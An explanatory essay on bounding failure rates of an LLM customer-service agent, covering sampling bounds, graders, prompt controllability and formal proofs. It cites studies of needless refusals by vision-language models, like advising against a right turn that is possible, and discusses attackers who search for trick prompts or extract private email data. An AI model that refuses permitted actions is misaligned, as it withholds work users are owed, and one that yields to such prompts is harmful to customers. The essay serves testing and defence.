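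A test that finds no failures doesn't show that failures are impossible. Three thousand ordinary runs would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99.7% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues look for such rare failures using the model's own token probabilities. Their program searches the tree of possible continuations, starting with those it predicts from the model's internal states are most likely to go wrong, and adds up the exact probabilities of the bad answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true failure rate, because unexplored answers could only add to it. In tests on small open models, the search often found failures when sampling with the same budget found none. Most of these failures had probabilities far below one in a million.

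The formula also assumes independent runs, but messages in the same conversation aren't independent. If the shop tests 150 conversations of 20 messages each, the 3,000 messages may give little more information than 150 independent runs, for which the formula gives 3/150, or 2%. Counting whole conversations is safer than counting messages.

The shop must also choose the prompt and the number of runs before testing, because prompt-hacking can produce a clean record too. If it tries 20 versions that each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes 3,000 runs without a failure is about 64%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses separate sets of examples for writing candidate prompts, for choosing and certifying one, and for the final evaluation.

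### Adding up the parts

Suppose the tests show that the agent refunds the wrong order in at most 0.1% of conversations, refunds the wrong amount in at most 0.4%, and makes an unsupported promise in at most 0.5%. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum:

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) ≤ 0.1% + 0.4% + 0.5% = 1.0%

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, state the same rule using probabilities of success. If three layers of an agent work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three work with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, which here is 0.999 + 0.996 + 0.995 − 2 = 0.990.

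The sum is an upper limit on the total, whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the total would fall only to 0.997%. If the two rarer mistakes happened only in conversations that also contained an unsupported promise, the total would be 0.5%.

The sum does require all three rates to describe the same kind of conversation. The list of mistakes must also be complete, since any other mistake that nobody thought of would add to the total. Finally, all three bounds must be correct at once. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could reach 15%. Allowing each bound a third of the 5% solves this but takes more runs:

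| Mistake | Bound | Clean runs at 95% for each | Clean runs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,093 |
| Wrong amount | 0.4% | 748 | 1,022 |
| Unsupported promise | 0.5% | 598 | 817 |

One set of 4,093 conversations can serve for all three, and staff need to check only a random 817 of them for promises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which certifies rules for when a model should decline to answer, divides its allowance in the same way. In one case it found no errors of one kind in 41 answers and none of another kind in 22. Because these samples were so small, the upper bounds on the error rates were still 7% and 13%.

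Multiplying failure rates is much riskier than adding them. Suppose a second model screens the replies and missed 2% of unsupported promises in its own tests. It is tempting to multiply 0.5% by 2% and claim 0.01%, but the correct formula is

P(promise gets through) = P(agent makes it) × P(screen misses it, given that the agent made it)

The screen may perform worst on the very promises this agent makes. Bensalem and colleagues point out that when several layers use the same model, a single fault can make them all fail. Using different models helps only partly, because they share much of their training data.

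Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no single layer of checks is enough, because the necessary information arrives at different stages. A check that runs before the agent opens the records can't take into account that the depot has just marked the parcel as lost. The researchers describe each layer by a contract, under which the layer guarantees a result with a stated probability as long as some assumption holds. Each layer's result becomes the next layer's assumption. In the shop, for example, the amount reader relies on the right order having been chosen. The formula for composing contracts is simple, but the probabilities are hard to obtain, and the paper lists estimating them from dependent steps as an open problem.

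### Inputs that differ from the tests

These bounds hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the agent fails with 0.02% of ordinary customers and with 8% of those who try to trick it. If 1% of customers try, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 8% ≈ 0.1%

Then somebody posts a trick online and the share rises to 20%. The overall rate becomes 1.6%, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed. A customer who makes ten independent attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also search for a phrase that works every time. Ordinary customers would never type it, so no sample of their messages, however large, would reveal it.

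New users can invalidate a bound even if they mean no harm. If the shop tested only English messages and then starts selling in Germany, it has no evidence about German ones. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken gradually as inputs move away from the tested ones. They concede that this requires a measure of distance between meanings, which nobody yet has for language. Until then, the shop can keep checking a random sample of live conversations, which tracks changes in its customers after a delay. The proof about the payment checker doesn't depend on who the customers are.

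### When a model does the grading

The shop may use a model to check each tested reply for unsupported promises. If this grader catches a share s of real breaches, a test that finds no breaches bounds only the rate of breaches the grader would catch. The bound on the rate of all breaches is 1/s times as large.

The shop has to estimate s as well. Suppose it gives the grader 50 replies that people have marked as breaches, and the grader misses four. To make two bounds hold together with 95% confidence, the shop allows each a 2.5% chance of error. The miss rate could then be as high as 19.2%, so s is at least 80.8%. If the grader flags nothing in 3,000 conversations, the rate of detectable breaches is at most 0.123%, and the true rate is at most

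0.123% / 0.808 = 0.15%

Only examples of real breaches count towards s. If 10,000 labelled replies include 30 breaches, s is 30, and even a grader that caught all 30 might be missing nearly 10% of breaches. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* states the necessary assumption that the labelled breaches are independent draws from the same distribution as the breaches the grader will process later. Examples that the shop invents probably don't qualify, because people tend to write obvious ones such as "I guarantee delivery on Friday". The grader could catch all of those and still miss a subtler breach such as "in time for the party".

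### Which outputs a prompt can reach

A failure rate describes what the agent does with the inputs it usually gets. Control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics behind systems such as autopilots, deals with what a system can be made to do by any input. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to prompts. They fix some text x₀ and let someone place a prompt u of up to k tokens in front of it. With greedy decoding, the reachable set is

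Rₖ(x₀) = {y : for some u of at most k tokens, the model continues u x₀ with y}

A model is controllable if every output is reachable from every x₀ by some prompt, however long. Nobody can check this directly, so a second definition, k-ε controllability, uses a dataset of pairs (x₀, y). A model is k-ε controllable if y lies outside Rₖ(x₀) for at most a share ε of the pairs.

In one experiment, researchers took passages from Wikipedia and used an optimiser to search for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next one. On models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, the optimiser succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the passage's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 most likely tokens. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

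For the shop this is mostly a warning, because customers supply tokens too, and an output that is unlikely in ordinary use can still be possible to produce. However, the experiment covered only the next token, and steering a model through an entire refund call is harder. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on the output of a single self-attention head, a component through which tokens influence each other. The limit follows from the weights alone, but it doesn't show what a whole model can't write.

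Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by random sampling, which also works for closed models. They measure some attribute of the output, such as its length, and divide the possible values into N groups. All m samples miss a group of probability p or more with a chance of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such group is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, which is no more than δ if

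m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The theorem also requires m to be at least N. With ten groups and both p and δ at 5%, 104 samples are enough. With two groups, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and p lowered to 0.1%, the formula gives 3,688. This is close to the earlier count of clean runs because the argument is almost the same. As before, if no unacceptable output appears, such outputs are rare for prompts drawn from the chosen distribution, but someone deliberately searching for a prompt that produces one may still find it.

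*GenCtrl* then defines the controllable set as the outputs reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting conversations. To estimate it, the program samples k starts and keeps only the outputs that it could reach from all of them, where

k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits how much the estimate wrongly includes. With α at 10% and both ε and δ at 5%, k is 57.

The experiments used easy requests and small models. With five examples in the prompt and five turns of feedback, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could produce text at every requested level of formality, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request but covered only 7% of the range when asked for sentences with a given average word length. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of that range but could not fully control whether its numbers were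 odd or even. Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, did better.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish controllability from calibration, which means getting the value one asked for. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31% formality, and a scoring program rated the answer at 99.72%. Told that this was too formal, the model produced answers rated at 99.64%, then 99.62%, then 99.64%. Two image generators could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested. A shop needs calibration at least as much as controllability, because an agent that can ask a manager isn't much use if it asks at the wrong times. The guarantees also no longer hold if someone changes the inputs, the starting conversations or the measurement.

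Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, argue that some errors would remain however well the model was trained. They treat language as a channel with limited capacity. If a family contains more tasks than the channel can distinguish, the model can't tell some of them apart, so it can't get them all right. Four rules for a shop are probably far below that limit, but the suggested remedy of giving the system more information through other routes, such as an external memory, still fits.

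### Certifying behaviour over a written distribution

A bound depends on its input distribution, so it helps to write that distribution down. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for this. A Lumos program draws a random scenario from a graph of related items, turns it into a prompt, sends it to the model, and has an outside judge mark the answer. After a set number of draws, it computes a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. The shop's program might draw an order value, a language and a claim about a manager, each with stated probabilities. When tricksters become more common, the shop can change one number and run the program again.

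The researchers tested two models that answer questions about images. Each result is based on 200 simulated driving scenes, and the table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava 1.5 7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop here? | Llava 1.5 7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
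| Must the vehicle stop here? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |

A right turn was always possible in these scenes, so the wrong answers were needless refusals, such as advising against the turn because of poor visibility. *Lumos* still presents the 3–10% as a critical safety failure. Llava's result on stopping in clear weather seems more alarming, because in one case the model told the vehicle to drive on towards a barrier. Even when an interval is statistically sound, someone may still need to check what the judge counted as wrong.

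Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates depend on the judge's accuracy. A written distribution can also be precise but unrealistic, because customers don't write from templates.

They also combine sampling with proof in one experiment. For each sampled prompt, a separate tool called Beaver computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a bad answer, so the program doesn't rely on a single answer to each prompt. Beaver works only for failures that later text can't undo, such as revealing a private address. With 95% confidence, the small model Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it.

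### Proofs about the network itself

A proof about the model's weights could cover every input without sampling. For a tiny model, the proof can try all the inputs. A network that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. For inputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, which is too many to try, so a proof has to use some understanding of how the network works.

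*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tried this on one-layer transformers that lacked some of the usual components and had the task of finding the largest number. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers first work out an explanation of the network. They then write a verifier, a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher minimum, a shorter computation, or both.

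The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and a proof must assume the worst about the remainder. If 20 unexplained contributions can each move a score up or down by 1, the proof has to allow for a shift of 20, although contributions with random signs would typically add up to only about 4 or 5. These allowances grow as they pass through the network. Gross and colleagues suggest using arguments about typical cases instead, which would be easier to obtain but would not be proofs.

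*Evaluating Explanations* cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Commercial models have many layers and a much messier task. Chaudhary and colleagues consider proofs from the weights unworkable for such models because the methods don't scale, lose precision and need weights that vendors keep private. Even a perfect method would need a formal version of rule (d), which the shop doesn't have.

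*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a much broader programme. It would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces checkable evidence that the AI system meets the specification. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate safety, as the builders of other safety-critical systems do. The paper argues that this could be done without making the AI systems uncompetitive.

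The work on statistical guarantees suggests two objections. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer yes-or-no proofs where possible, but note that guarantees from formal models weaken in real conditions, with noisy sensors and facts nobody can observe. Chaudhary and colleagues raise doubts about scale. This second objection is easier to answer, because a proof can be about something outside the network, such as the shop's payment checker. The world model is a harder problem. For refunds it is a table of orders and approvals, but a system that gives medical advice would need a description of its patients accurate enough to support proofs.

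### Replacing the model

When the shop changes its model, its written rules and its proofs about code remain valid. The grammar also stays the same, but the software has to rebuild the masks for the new vocabulary. The old failure rates no longer apply, because they describe the old model under a particular prompt. Bensalem and colleagues say the same of their contracts, which keep their structure but need new probabilities from new runs. Even the grader's miss rate may change if the new agent phrases its unsupported promises differently.

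Reiter notes in *Software engineering of prompts* that maintenance accounts for most of the lifetime cost of successful software, and that a prompt that worked well on the retired GPT-4 may not work on GPT-5.4. Behaviour the prompt doesn't specify is especially likely to change, as happened with the GPT-4o updates.

Developers usually guard against this with a regression suite, a set of cases they rerun after every change. The shop's suite should include every failure the shop has found. These cases are good at catching old faults that return, but they aren't typical of customers' messages, so the suite's pass rate can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in use. To estimate that, the shop needs a fresh random sample, ideally copies of recent messages that the new model answers without sending anything.

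Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, *AgentAssay* (2026) runs each scenario many times and passes the agent only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above a threshold. At the 95% level, an agent whose true success rate is below the threshold passes at most 5% of the time. To pass a 99% threshold, an agent would need 368 runs without a failure. The paper proves the 5% limit for the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, but the tool uses an approximation with similar coverage.

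It takes even more runs to show that a new model is worse than the old one. In OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, GPT-5 Thinking scored 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. If these are treated as separate samples of 596 conversations, two equally good models would differ by that much about three times in ten. The shop would need about 3,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its failure rate from 2% to 3%. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), which compares possible actions for an agent after a failure, found a similar problem. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs of each action identified it 97.9% of the time. When it led by six points, even 512 runs almost never identified it. The paper's method is cautious because it makes few assumptions, but a more sensitive test would still need several hundred runs.

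A shop can postpone all this by pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of the newest. Pinning prevents silent updates to the weights, though the effects of batching and caching remain. When the vendor retires that version, the shop has to revise its prompt for a replacement and repeat its tests by the vendor's deadline. With an open model, the shop can keep using the same weights for as long as it has hardware to run them, but the model's faults will remain.

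How much testing each model replacement requires depends on how many judgements the program leaves to the model. The shop's plan required 4,093 clean conversations mainly because of the strict bound on refunding the wrong order. If customers picked the order from a list on the screen, ordinary code would handle that step, and 921 conversations would be enough for the other two bounds.
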